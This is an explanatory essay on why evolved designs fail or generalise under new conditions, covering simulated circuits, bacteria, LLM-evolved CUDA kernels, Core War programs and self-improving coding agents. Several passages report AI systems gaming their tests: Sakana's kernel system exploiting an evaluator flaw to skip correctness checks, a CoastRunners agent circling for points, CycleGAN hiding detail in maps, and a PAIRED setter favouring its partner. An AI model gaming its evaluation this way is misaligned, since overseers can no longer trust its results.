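Evolution can reach a changing goal more easily than a fixed one, which seems odd. Kashtan and colleagues explained this with a model simple enough to solve exactly.

In one model, a device has two inputs and two outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The first goal is for inputs of (1, 1) to give outputs of (1, 1). If the first output's weights are *a* and *b*, this requires *a* + *b* = 1, which infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy. The model also applies a small penalty proportional to the square of each weight. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 incur half the penalty of weights of 1 and 0, so if the goal stays constant, the device evolves to mix its inputs.

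The second goal is for the input (1, −1) to give the output (1, −1), which requires *a* − *b* = 1. Only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 satisfy both equations. If the goals alternate, the device settles close to those weights, and each output depends only on its own input.

When both devices receive the inputs (3, 5), which appeared in neither goal, the device that evolved with two goals returns (3, 5) and the other returns (4, 4). If the rule behind the goals is that each output should copy its own input, the first device has generalised immediately. A single design can do this because the two goals concern different inputs and don't conflict. The logic circuits' goals, G1 and G2, however, require different answers to the same inputs, so a circuit can't satisfy both unless it receives a signal indicating which goal applies. Without that signal, evolution can at most provide a quick change from one goal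 to the other.

The model also explains the speed. Under the first goal alone, the device soon reaches weights that add up to 1. After that, solutions differ only in the small cost, so the weights move slowly towards the solution with the lowest cost. If the cost counts for 1 per cent as much as the errors, they move at a rate of 0.02 in the model's units. When the goals alternate rapidly, each one pushes the weights away from solutions that suit only the other, and the slowest rate rises to 2.02, about 100 times as fast. Kashtan and colleagues compare the slow movement under a single goal to the long plateaus on which populations in more complex systems make no visible progress.

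### Goals that no ancestor had met

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested whether such populations were also better prepared for new goals. The title comes from a theory by the biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart, who argue that organisms are built so that random mutations tend to produce potentially useful changes. For example, many different mutations can change the shape of a finch's beak by altering the amount of a single growth signal, because bone, muscle and blood vessels all adjust to that signal.

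Parter and colleagues used logic circuits again, along with simulated RNA molecules, which are chains of chemical units whose sequence determines the shape they fold into. One RNA goal was a cloverleaf with three folded arms. The related goals replaced one arm with an open loop.

They first switched each population to a goal related to its last one. Populations with a history of changing goals often adapted within a single generation, usually through one or two mutations. Those that had evolved under a constant goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations. But this comparison favours the populations with changing goals, because they had encountered the new goal before.

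For a fairer test, the researchers defined a family of goals with the same structure as the old ones. A circuit goal belongs to the family if it has the form

*u* = *f*( *g*(*x*, *y*), *h*(*w*, *z*) )

so that one function handles *x* and *y*, another handles *w* and *z*, and a third combines the results. Only 520 of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs have this form. The researchers then mixed equal numbers of genomes from the two histories, set a goal that was new to both, and recorded whose descendants took over.

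When the new goal combined familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, descendants of the varied populations took over in about 75 per cent of the circuit runs and 68 per cent of the RNA runs. When one part of the goal was itself new, such as an AND in place of one of the XORs, they took over in about 70 per cent of the circuit runs. Their advantage was greater when the new goal was harder. In the RNA model, however, neither side had a significant advantage when part of the goal was new.

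With randomly chosen circuit goals, the varied and unprepared populations won equally often. The varied populations had an advantage only on goals built like their old ones, and even there the unprepared populations won between a quarter and a third of the contests.

The genomes evolved under varying goals had a few positions that acted as switches. Changing one could turn an XOR module into its opposite, or open a folded arm of an RNA molecule, without disturbing anything else. In the circuits, a typical mutation to one module changed the others by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 in circuits evolved under constant goals. This smaller effect makes it easier to alter one part without breaking the rest.

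The genomes that evolved under varied goals had this readiness but were less robust to mutation than those that evolved under a constant goal, since a genome that can gain a new behaviour through one mutation can also lose its current behaviour that way. The readiness also declined sharply within a few tens of generations when Parter and colleagues held the goal constant and penalised circuits of more than ten gates. An engineer who evolves a circuit under varied goals and then spends the last part of the run trimming it under a single goal may therefore lose most of the benefit.

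### Evolution and overfitting

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, looked for the general conditions under which evolution produces this kind of preparation. One of them, Richard Watson, had already shown with others that, in one model of development, selection changes the interactions between genes in a way that is mathematically equivalent to learning in a neural network. If evolution does work this way, known remedies for overfitting should have counterparts in evolution.

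In this model, one set of genes gives the starting levels of an organism's traits. Another set controls how the traits influence one another as the organism develops into an adult. The second set mutates much more slowly, so it can gradually capture regularities that persist from one environment to the next.

The traits come in four groups, pictured as insect parts such as front wings, antennae and a tail. Each group has two useful states, roughly "present" and "absent", and each environment favours a particular combination. Kouvaris and colleagues defined a class of eight combinations and evolved the organism on three of them, changing the target every 20,000 generations. They then gave the evolved network random starting levels and recorded how often it produced each of the eight combinations.

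At first, evolution improved the match to both the three training targets and the whole class. Later, the match to the training targets kept improving while the match to the class got worse. The network was overfitting, increasingly producing only the adults that selection had already favoured.

With only three targets, misleading links between body parts are hard to avoid. Because three is an odd number, the targets in which two parts have matching states can never equal in number those in which they differ. If wings and antennae are both present or both absent in two of the three targets, a link that makes them develop together helps more often than it hurts. But the link reflects only the choice of targets, and it makes other useful combinations rarer.

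Kouvaris and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy for overfitting. The first was to add small random numbers to the target in every generation, which made it harder for the network to fit the targets' accidental details. Machine-learning researchers similarly add noise to training examples. In the simulations, the noise delayed overfitting but did not prevent it.

The second remedy was a cost on the interactions between traits:

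fitness = match to the current target − *λ* × cost

where *λ* sets how much the cost matters. One version charged for the square of each interaction's strength, which machine-learning researchers call L2 regularisation. The other charged for the strength itself, which they call L1. The difference matters most for weak interactions. Reducing a strength from 0.2 to 0.1 saves 0.03 under the squared cost and 0.1 under the plain one. Reducing it from 0.02 to 0.01 saves only 0.0003 under the squared cost but still saves 0.01 under the plain one. The squared cost therefore leaves many weak links in place, while the plain cost removes them.

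The squared cost stopped the match to the whole class from deteriorating, but the network still could not produce one of the eight combinations. With the plain cost, it produced all eight, although it had evolved on only three. The links within each body part, which had helped in every environment, survived, and the accidental links between parts disappeared. A range of strengths for the cost worked, but a somewhat higher one prevented the network from learning anything.

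Finally, the researchers froze the interactions and let only the starting levels evolve towards each target. Organisms with the plain cost adapted fastest. This is still the second kind of success, because the network has no information about which environment it is in. It makes all eight adults easy to reach, but selection must still find the right one.

In Parter and colleagues' circuits, a penalty for extra gates had the opposite effect and helped destroy the population's readiness. The two results are compatible. Under a constant goal, the design with the lowest penalty may be one that tangles its parts together, like the device with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. When the goals vary, tangled parts cause errors after each change, and the penalty removes links that are useful only some of the time. Favoring simple designs therefore can't replace varied conditions, but it can make them more effective.

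Kouvaris and colleagues also tested the remedy on a problem that suited it. They built the class from body parts that vary independently, so a network with no links between parts was exactly right. If real environments favoured front wings only in insects that also had a tail, removing the link between the two would leave many offspring with useless combinations. The researchers acknowledge that a preference for fewer links is not guaranteed to help, in evolution or in machine learning.

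### Cells that adapt and cells that cope

*Evolution of evolvability and phenotypic plasticity in virtual cells* (2017) reports both kinds of success in one model. Its simulated cells had evolved to keep their internal chemistry stable while their food supply fluctuated. The researchers then changed three constants together: how fast a molecule leaked through the cell's membrane, how fast proteins broke down, and how much product the cell got from a reaction. The cells had never met such changes, but they re-adapted quickly.

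The researchers kept switching the constants back and forth. When the changes were rare, the cells' genomes became organised so that they could adapt with very few mutations. Under frequent changes, the cells evolved regulation that worked in each environment without any mutation, although this took longer to evolve. The rate of change therefore affects which kind of preparation a population acquires, as well as how well it performs.

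Regulation was possible because a cell's own chemistry gave it information about its surroundings, as sensors did for the pole-balancing controllers. An evolved circuit that can't sense temperature can't switch to a different behaviour when it gets hot, so it needs one behaviour that works at every temperature.

### Bacteria at a constant temperature

Programmers decide what simulated environments have in common, but nobody designed the effects of heat to be separable, and heat affects nearly every molecule in a cell at once. Bacteria are therefore a good physical test, and they can evolve for thousands of generations in a laboratory.

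Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001), in *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations*, studied 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had lived at 37 °C for 20,000 generations. Their maximum growth rates had improved between 27 and 39 °C, but tended to be lower than their ancestor's at 20 °C and at 41 to 42 °C. Adapting to 37 °C therefore improved growth at temperatures up to 10 °C colder but only about 2 °C hotter. Like Thompson's tone discriminator, the bacteria performed worse outside a limited range but did not fail completely.

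There are two likely explanations. Mutations that help at 37 °C may do harm at other temperatures, or mutations that are harmless at 37 °C may accumulate and damage abilities that the bacteria no longer use. The second process should continue at a fairly steady rate, but most of the loss happened early, when the bacteria were adapting fastest. Cooper and colleagues therefore favoured the first explanation.

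These trade-offs are common but not inevitable. Bennett and Lenski (2007), in *An Experimental Test of Evolutionary Trade-Offs During Temperature Adaptation*, evolved 24 lines of *E. coli* at 20 °C for 2,000 generations and tested them at 40 °C. Fitness at 40 °C fell by 9.4 per cent on average, but only 15 lines showed a significant loss, and one improved. Lines that gained more at 20 °C did not tend to lose more at 40 °C.

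This gives engineers a reason to repeat an evolutionary run several times and test each result in conditions left out of training, since some runs may produce a design that tolerates those conditions by luck. But the bacteria had an advantage over circuits that start from random bits, because their ancestor could already grow at 40 °C and each line only had to keep that ability.

### Bacteria in changing temperatures

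If a constant temperature tends to produce specialists, a varying one might produce generalists. *Fluctuating temperature leads to evolution of thermal generalism* (Ketola, Mikonranta and colleagues, 2013) tested this with the bacterium *Serratia marcescens*. Some populations evolved at a constant 31 °C, and others at temperatures that varied daily between 24 and 38 °C, with the same average.

The bacteria that evolved in fluctuating temperatures grew better across a range of temperatures. They also grew better in the presence of single-celled predators and viruses that infect bacteria, although they had not encountered either while evolving. Their advantage was less clear with harmful chemicals. They were less able to cause disease in fruit flies, so generalism was a disadvantage in at least one setting.

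This is success of the first kind, because the bacteria had an advantage in the new environments without evolving further there. It is also the broadest such success among these experiments, since a virus is a different kind of stress from temperature. The reason for the advantage is less clear. Heat and infection may both damage a cell in ways that the same repair machinery can fix, or the fluctuating regime may have selected for faster growth in general, which would help under almost any stress. Growth measurements alone can't distinguish these explanations.

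Other experiments support part of this result. *Evolution of thermal performance curves* (2022), a review of selection experiments, reports that *E. coli* evolved in alternating high and low temperatures became less sensitive to temperature than specialists evolved at constant temperatures. In another experiment, *E. coli* adapted more to heat than to cold, so equal exposure does not guarantee equal tolerance. *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal-like organism, evolved under random daily changes between high and low temperatures and did at least as well as the specialists from each temperature.

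*Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* (2021) describes *E. coli* populations that evolved while the temperature alternated between 15 °C and 43 °C, both of which are hard on the bacteria. Populations that grew significantly faster than their ancestor at both temperatures were called generalists, and those that did so at only one were called specialists. Regular alternation favoured generalists. Its timing depended on the growth of the culture, so the bacteria had to grow at each temperature. Random alternation favoured specialists, possibly because a population can then do most of its growing at one temperature, and selection mostly favours growth at that temperature even if the temperature changes often.

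There is also evidence that fluctuation can make later adaptation harder. Ketola and Kronholm (2023), in *Experimental evolution of evolutionary potential in fluctuating environments*, compared bacterial strains that had evolved in a constant environment with strains from two fluctuating ones. Strains from the fluctuating environments showed more non-genetic variation, which makes selection on genetic differences less effective. Suppose the parents of the next generation grow 10 per cent faster than average. If genes account for half of the variation in growth, the offspring will grow about 5 per cent faster than average, but if genes account for only a quarter, they will grow about 2.5 per cent faster. A population can therefore become better at coping with change immediately but worse at adapting afterwards, roughly the reverse of what happened in the logic circuits.

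Simulations of whole populations don't settle the disagreement. In a study published in December 2025, researchers at the University of Vermont and the University of Cambridge followed digital organisms through thousands of generations to learn whether environmental fluctuations prepare a population for the future or merely force it to keep re-adapting. They found "remarkable variation" among populations in different variable environments, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Environmental Fluctuations Can Help or Hinder Evolution* (2025).

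Evidence from bacteria in nature is weaker still. Parter and colleagues found that species from more variable habitats have more modular networks of chemical reactions, as the work on changing goals would predict. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) repeated the comparison with more complete data and did not confirm the link. The earlier pattern probably came from gaps in what biologists then knew about the reactions.

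### What the new condition has to share with the old ones

In the simulations, preparation helped only when the new case shared structure with the old ones. In Parter and colleagues' circuits, the shared structure was the division of the inputs into two pairs, and in Kouvaris and colleagues' insects, it was a set of body parts that could be combined freely. When goals were random, they had no such structure, and a history of varied goals did not help. The *Serratia* result fits this pattern only if heat, viruses and predators make some of the same demands on a cell, which is plausible but unproven.

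The requirement also explains how a system can succeed beyond its training range without foresight. Suppose a circuit has evolved to compute XOR in one module and combine results in another. The goal (*x* AND *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*) was not among its training goals, but it belongs to the same family and most of its parts appeared in them. Similarly, the device that copied (3, 5) correctly had never received numbers that large, but it only needed to follow the same rule as before.

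Operating conditions seldom belong to such a clear family, so an engineer has to work out how a new condition physically affects the device. Suppose a circuit evolves at one temperature, with a supply voltage that varies enough to make its gates run up to 10 per cent slower or faster. If a hotter room slows the gates by 5 per cent, the delays are still within the range the circuit evolved with, and it should work at once if it depends only on delays. But heat also makes stored charge leak away faster, and varying the voltage may not reproduce that effect. Thompson's original tone discriminator probably kept time by leaking charge, so evolving it with slower and faster gates might have done little to prepare it for heat.

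## Do programs evolved by language models have the same weakness, and does the same remedy work?

The circuits and robot controllers in earlier experiments evolved through random mutation. Since about 2022, researchers have also evolved computer programs by having a large language model propose the changes. These programs run on ordinary digital hardware, so they can't depend on leaking charge or a nearby radio signal. They can still depend on anything else that stays the same in every test, and some have.

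### A language model in place of random mutation

A system that evolves programs with a language model keeps a collection of programs and their scores. In each round, it shows the model a few of them and asks for a better version. An automatic evaluator runs the new program, checks its output and scores it, and the system keeps the best programs for later rounds. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues credit Joel Lehman and others with first showing that this method can solve unfamiliar tasks. They also cite AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system that applied it to scheduling, chip design and matrix multiplication.

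A random change to a program usually breaks it. A language model has learned from a great deal of human code, so many more of its changes produce a program that runs. Training on human code might also make the evolved programs more robust, because people usually write code to work on more than one input and more than one machine. But the system still keeps whatever scores well, so a program can come to depend on the evaluator, its test inputs and the computer it runs on, just as Thompson's circuit depended on the conditions in his laboratory.

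### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented a system that evolves kernels. A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most neural networks. Programmers write kernels for NVIDIA's GPUs in CUDA, an extension of C++, and few people can write fast ones.

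Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, started from operations written in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. A language model translated each operation into a working kernel, which became the ancestor for evolution. In each generation, the system showed several language models up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest so that the models could infer what had helped, and asked for four new ones. It compared each new kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed the kernel on an H100, a powerful NVIDIA GPU. The measure of success was:

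speed-up = PyTorch's running time / the kernel's running time

The team used 250 operations from KernelBench, a standard set of tests. The median speed-up was 1.34, and 186 kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch. On the project's web page, Lange and colleagues reported much higher speed-ups of 381 and 147 for two of the operations, and the newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted a claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x".

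A Twitter user who examined these kernels noticed that some were bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a trade-press report updated on 24 February, quotes the company's correction. The system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in a number of cases "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness". A kernel that used the flaw could score well without computing the right answer, much as Layzell's evolved radio scored well without generating a signal of its own.

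Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results put the real gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to a summary on Techmeme. That is a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times. The original median was already in this range, so the correction mainly affected the largest claimed speed-ups.

The modest claims weren't entirely reliable either. *KernelFoundry* (2026) reports new measurements of some of the original kernels. Most were slower than Sakana had first reported, though a few were faster, and many were slower than PyTorch. Speed-ups vary with the hardware and software, so a change of set-up may explain part of the difference.

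### What was left of the speed-ups

Sakana's researchers then looked for flaws in KernelBench itself. They published the results in September 2025 in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) lists as a revised version of the first paper. They ran an improved version of their system on 200 of the 250 tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the nearly 90 tasks they judged to be flawed, the average fell to 1.49, so more than three-quarters of the apparent gain over PyTorch had come from including those tasks. Because this was a new run, it doesn't show how many of the original kernels were sound.

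Two examples show how a flawed task can produce a huge speed-up. One kernel was 51 times as fast as PyTorch at multiplying by a diagonal matrix. Such a matrix has zeros everywhere except along its diagonal, so multiplying by it only rescales each row of the other matrix. The PyTorch program used for comparison did not take advantage of this, so it was easy to beat. Another kernel was 124 times as fast on a task that averaged each group of numbers into one and then applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The share of a single number is always 1, so the kernel filled in 1 whatever the data.

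Both of these kernels give the right answer for every input, so testing them on more inputs would not have exposed the problem. The researchers had to discard the tasks instead. On other tasks, right answers were hard to distinguish from wrong ones, because the correct outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01 or hardly changed when the input did. If a checker tolerates errors of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass any task whose correct outputs all lie in that range.

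Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which checks each kernel with several input sizes, ways of setting the network's initial weights, and sets of random numbers. It tolerates errors of only about 0.00001. This is Thompson's remedy for circuits, which roboticists call domain randomisation, but Lange and colleagues used it only to test correctness. During evolution, their system timed each kernel on only one input size and one type of GPU.

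On the new benchmark, most of the evolved kernels for running a network were 2 to 4 times as fast as PyTorch, and one was more than 12 times as fast. Kernels for the "backward" calculations needed for training were at best 1.2 times as fast.

### New input sizes and new chips

Lange and colleagues timed some finished kernels on input sizes not used during their evolution. Kernels for two simple operations did worse on the new sizes. One was layer normalisation, which rescales a set of numbers to a standard average and spread. But a kernel for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept its advantage.

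One possible reason is that a simple operation offers few ways to save time except dividing up the work to suit a particular size. A ResNet block contains several operations, and merging them saves time at any size. If so, the ResNet kernel generalised because the best improvement happened to work at any size, not because anything selected for generality.

Each of these runs took less than two hours on four GPUs and cost about $5 in language model fees. Each tested only about 40 kernels, compared with about 250,000 circuits in Thompson's original run. So kernels can come to depend on one input size after very little selection, perhaps because the language models could already tune code for a particular size in many ways.

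The team also took 12 kernels that had evolved on the H100 and ran them on two other NVIDIA GPUs. The table shows the speed-ups of five of them over PyTorch on the same GPU.

| Kernel | H100 (used in evolution) | RTX 4090 | A6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 12.52 | 4.08 | 6.33 |
| Convolution and pooling | 3.40 | 4.39 | 4.28 |
| ResNet block | 2.49 | 1.34 | 1.40 |
| Linear layer (backward) | 1.19 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
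| Max pooling (backward) | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Nine of the 12 kernels beat PyTorch on the H100. Of those nine, seven also beat it on the RTX 4090 and eight on the A6000. No candidate had run on the RTX 4090 or the A6000 during evolution, so these results test the kernels outside the conditions they were evolved in.

The kernels worked much better after the change than the oscillator that Whitley's team evolved, which failed even on other chips of the same model. A CUDA kernel uses only instructions that NVIDIA supports on each of these GPUs, so it has the same kind of guarantee as a conventional digital circuit. The guarantee doesn't cover the kernels' speed, which did depend on the H100.

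Later systems protect the evaluator more carefully. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), the language models can edit only the kernel, while the test program, the data and the reference answers stay fixed. This stops a system from raising its score by rewriting the test. But because the test never changes, the kernels may still come to depend on its particular data and sizes.

### Fixed and growing opponents in Core War

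Kumar and colleagues varied the conditions during evolution. They used Core War, a game from 1984 in which short programs compete inside a simulated computer. The programs share a memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction. A program can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code, and usually wins by writing an instruction that stops the opponent when the opponent executes it.

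Each battle lasts up to 80,000 time steps. Every step is worth the same number of points, which the surviving programs split equally. If two programs both survive to the end, they get 1 point each. If one destroys the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 and the loser gets 0.5. The researchers averaged each score over 20 battles with random starting positions in memory.

They first took 294 programs written by people and evolved a new program against each one, using a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to propose 1,000 changes. For 96.3 per cent of the human programs, at least one of the evolved programs won or drew. But each evolved program had evolved against only one human program, and on average it beat or drew with only 27.9 per cent of them.

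The programs had specialised, but not completely. A program that the language model wrote in one attempt, without evolution, beat only 1.7 per cent of the human programs. That figure leaves out draws, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that programs evolved against one opponent also gained some skills that worked against others.

The starting positions had varied in every battle, so the evolved programs had to cope with being anywhere in memory. That did not prepare them for other opponents. Similarly, Thompson's tone discriminator handled new frequencies well but new temperatures badly.

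In the second experiment, the researchers first evolved a program against one human program, then added each round's champion to the opponents for the next round. They did this from 96 different starting programs and tested the champions against 317 human programs. On average, later champions beat or drew with more of the human programs. One of the better champions beat 80.1 per cent of them and drew with another 4.4 per cent, but it isn't typical, because the researchers picked it to show what the method can produce.

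This is good evidence of generalisation to new opponents, because each run included at most one human program as an opponent, the one it started from. All the other opponents were the run's own earlier champions. But the rules, memory size and battle length never changed, so the experiment doesn't show how the programs would do in a different version of the game.

Some of the improvement may also come from longer evolution, since each round started from the earlier champions. Kumar and colleagues don't report a run that used the same total amount of search against one unchanging opponent, which would separate the effect of longer evolution from that of changing opponents.

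The champions became more general even when each round's only opponent was the previous champion. But with only that opponent, evolution often produced cycles of three programs in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. There were 77 per cent fewer of these cycles when each program competed against as many as ten earlier champions. The cycles resemble the problem of populations that adapt to each new condition and lose their adaptation to the last one.

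Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as different. The tendency was weak and visible only across many runs. It suggests that Core War has a broadly effective strategy that different programs can implement. The most successful programs split into many parallel processes, which would help against almost any attacker because an opponent has to stop all of them.

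Using a variety of language models can help too. In *DEI*, a later study of Core War, four different models evolved programs that competed against the other models' programs. These programs did better against opponents held back for testing than programs evolved by copies of a single model with the same total effort.

### Coding agents on new tasks

A coding agent is a program that gives a language model tools to read, edit and run code, and instructions for approaching programming tasks. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had such an agent rewrite its own code. The language model stayed the same, and only the tools and procedures around it evolved. The researchers scored each new version on programming tasks and kept every version that could still edit code. A version was more likely to become the next parent if it had a high score and few offspring.

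They did this separately with two benchmarks, for 80 versions each. SWE-bench tasks require changes to existing Python projects, often in several files. Polyglot tasks mostly require writing a solution in one file, in one of several programming languages. The researchers then tested the best agents with other language models and on the other benchmark. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

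| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, same language model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents had acquired general skills and had not just overfitted to one benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench gained 14.7 percentage points over the starting agent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the 16.5 points gained by the agent evolved on Polyglot.

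The opposite transfer was much weaker. On SWE-bench, the agent evolved on Polyglot gained 4.5 points over the starting agent, compared with 30 for the agent evolved on SWE-bench itself. If both scores behind the 4.5-point gain come from 200 tasks, as the figures suggest, the agent solved 49 tasks and the starting agent solved 40, a difference that may be partly luck. The starting scores also suggest that the language model changed along with the benchmark in both transfers, which makes these tests harder.

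The difference between the benchmarks may explain the imbalance. An agent that can navigate a large project and edit several files can also write a single file, but Polyglot seldom requires the more complicated skill, so selection there does little to favour it. The changes that evolved on SWE-bench included adding tools to view and replace particular lines, making several attempts at a task, and having a language model choose the best attempt, all of which are useful for programming in general.

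The improvements also worked with new language models, but the gains varied widely. The agent evolved on SWE-bench gained 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 10 with o3-mini. In another test, an agent evolved only on the Python tasks in Polyglot did about as well in the other languages as one evolved on all of them.

A less demanding test showed the effect of lucky scores. During evolution on Polyglot, the researchers scored agents on at most 50 tasks, and the best agent solved 38 per cent of them. On the full benchmark it solved 30.7 per cent, while the starting agent's score hardly changed, from 14.0 to 14.2 per cent. Almost a third of the apparent improvement disappeared on a larger sample of the same kind of task, even though the benchmark and the model were the same.

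The tests on another benchmark and with other language models went beyond the conditions used for selection, but every task still involved programming, and the language models had presumably seen all of these programming languages in training. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the part of the system that decides what to improve next was designed by hand for coding benchmarks and could not evolve, which limits the method in other fields.

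### When the tests evolve as well

A fixed benchmark also limits how far an agent can improve, because selection can't favour a skill that the benchmark doesn't measure. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluator evolves alongside the agent and becomes more demanding as the agent gets better. Hillis similarly evolved test cases for his sorting networks.

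An evaluator that changes can develop faults. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from PAIRED, a reinforcement learning method in which one program sets the conditions and two others, a learner and the setter's partner, attempt the task. The setter earns a reward when its partner does well and the learner does badly, which is meant to produce conditions that are hard for the learner but not impossible. In a simulated robot task, the setter could change the resistance of the robot's joints while the robot was moving. It appeared to tell the two programs apart, and it made the task easy for its partner and very hard for the learner. Training failed as a result.

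The researchers never worked out exactly how the setter recognised its partner. But the failure shows that conditions must allow the learner to improve, as well as being hard and varied. In the second Core War experiment, the opponents were finished programs, so they couldn't adapt to favour one candidate over another.

### Is the weakness common to all optimisers?

Dharna and colleagues argue that complex learning systems in general produce surprising solutions, not just evolved ones. Some of their best evidence comes from methods without evolution. A program trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

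In another case, researchers used neither evolution nor reinforcement learning to train a network called CycleGAN, which had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn the maps back into the original photographs. A map has too little detail for this, so the network encoded the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people couldn't see. It passed the test without learning the general relationship between photographs and maps that the researchers wanted.

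The argument's logic is strong, because a weakness that never lowers a test score can survive reinforcement learning or evolution guided by a language model, just as it can survive evolution by random mutation.

Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such results are or whether every method produces fragile designs equally often. Many of the stories are also about a badly chosen goal, as in CoastRunners, rather than a system that failed when its conditions changed.

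There is some evidence that the method used to evolve a system affects how well it works in new conditions. Pagliuca and Nolfi's five algorithms produced pole-balancing controllers that performed very differently in new conditions, though partly because some algorithms learned the task better than others. The ResNet kernel and the agent evolved on SWE-bench also kept most of their advantage in at least one kind of new test, although nobody had selected them for that.

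Dharna and colleagues give another counterexample, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In 40 days it discovered the standard corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years. It then replaced some of them with its own, which top human players have since adopted. So optimisation alone can produce strategies that work for players who had no part in the training. But AlphaGo Zero's opponent improved whenever it did, so its success also supports the remedy of changing the conditions.

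We don't yet know whether language models make evolved programs more robust than random mutation would. Kumar and colleagues note that their Core War method could use random changes instead of a language model, but they don't report trying this.

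## Is it better to evolve one general device or to adapt each device where it is used?

Experimenters can vary the conditions during evolution to get one design that works everywhere. They can instead evolve a design for one device in one place, and evolve or tune it again when either changes. Thompson's tone discriminator needed only 100 more generations after he moved its population to a new part of the chip, so adapting again can take far less time than starting over. Adapting each device also lets evolution keep using physical quirks that a general design can't rely on.

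### Evolving again on a hot chip

Engineers usually prepare electronics for extreme temperatures with special materials, or with extra circuitry that cancels the effects of heat. Both approaches work only over a fixed temperature range. In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory tried changing the circuit itself. They used a field-programmable transistor array, a chip on which software can rewire individual transistors. The chip had 64 cells, each with 14 transistors and 44 switches.

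Researchers evolved three circuits at room temperature and heated the chip with a jet of hot air until the circuits performed badly. They then ran evolution again while the chip was still hot.

| Circuit | Task | Temperature | After evolving again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-wave rectifier | Follow one half of each wave and hold a steady voltage during the other | 280 °C | Worked, with about a third more error than at room temperature |
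| Amplifier | Double the size of a wave | 245 °C | Worked |
| Low-pass filter | Pass a 1 kHz tone and weaken a 10 kHz one | 230 °C | Partly recovered |

At room temperature, the filter passed the 1 kHz tone about five times as strongly as the 10 kHz tone. On the hot chip, this ratio fell to 1.6, and the 1 kHz tone came out at a quarter of its input strength. Further evolution restored the strength of the 1 kHz tone but raised the ratio only to 2.2, so the circuit was still a poor filter.

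Many of the laboratory's tests took less than 2 milliseconds per candidate, and a run of 100 to 200 generations took about 20 seconds, but Keymeulen and colleagues don't say how long the recoveries on the hot chip took. Above 280 °C, the switches stopped responding to their control signals, so evolution could no longer change the circuit. The surface of Venus, one of the team's intended destinations, is at about 460 °C. The processor that ran the algorithm also stayed at room temperature, and nobody tested how long a chip would last in such heat.

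Evolution recovers faster if it starts from the old population. Stoica's *Evolvable Hardware* describes an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, in which researchers damaged an evolved circuit by disconnecting wires between chips. Restarting from random circuits took about as long as the original run, but starting from the last population took about a third of that time and brought performance back to 90 per cent. A device that may have to adapt should therefore store its whole population, not only the best circuit.

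### Tuning each chip in the factory

Manufacturers have used a simpler version of local adaptation in a mass-market product. A mobile phone's receiver contains a filter that picks out one narrow band of frequencies. According to Tetsuya Higuchi's slides, *Evolvable Hardware Applications*, a filter is unusable if the centre of its band is off by even 1 per cent, but the amplifiers that set that centre frequency can vary by up to 20 per cent from chip to chip. No chip met the specification when it left the production line.

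Higuchi's group used a genetic algorithm to tune each filter chip before it shipped, by adjusting the small currents that control the chip's amplifiers. Phones have contained these filters since December 2001. *An AI-calibrated IF filter* (Murakawa, Adachi and colleagues, 2003) reports that tuning took a few seconds per chip and that 97 per cent of chips then met the specification. The filters took up 63 per cent less area than comparable commercial ones and used 26 per cent less power, presumably because a designer who can correct errors afterwards can use smaller and less accurate components.

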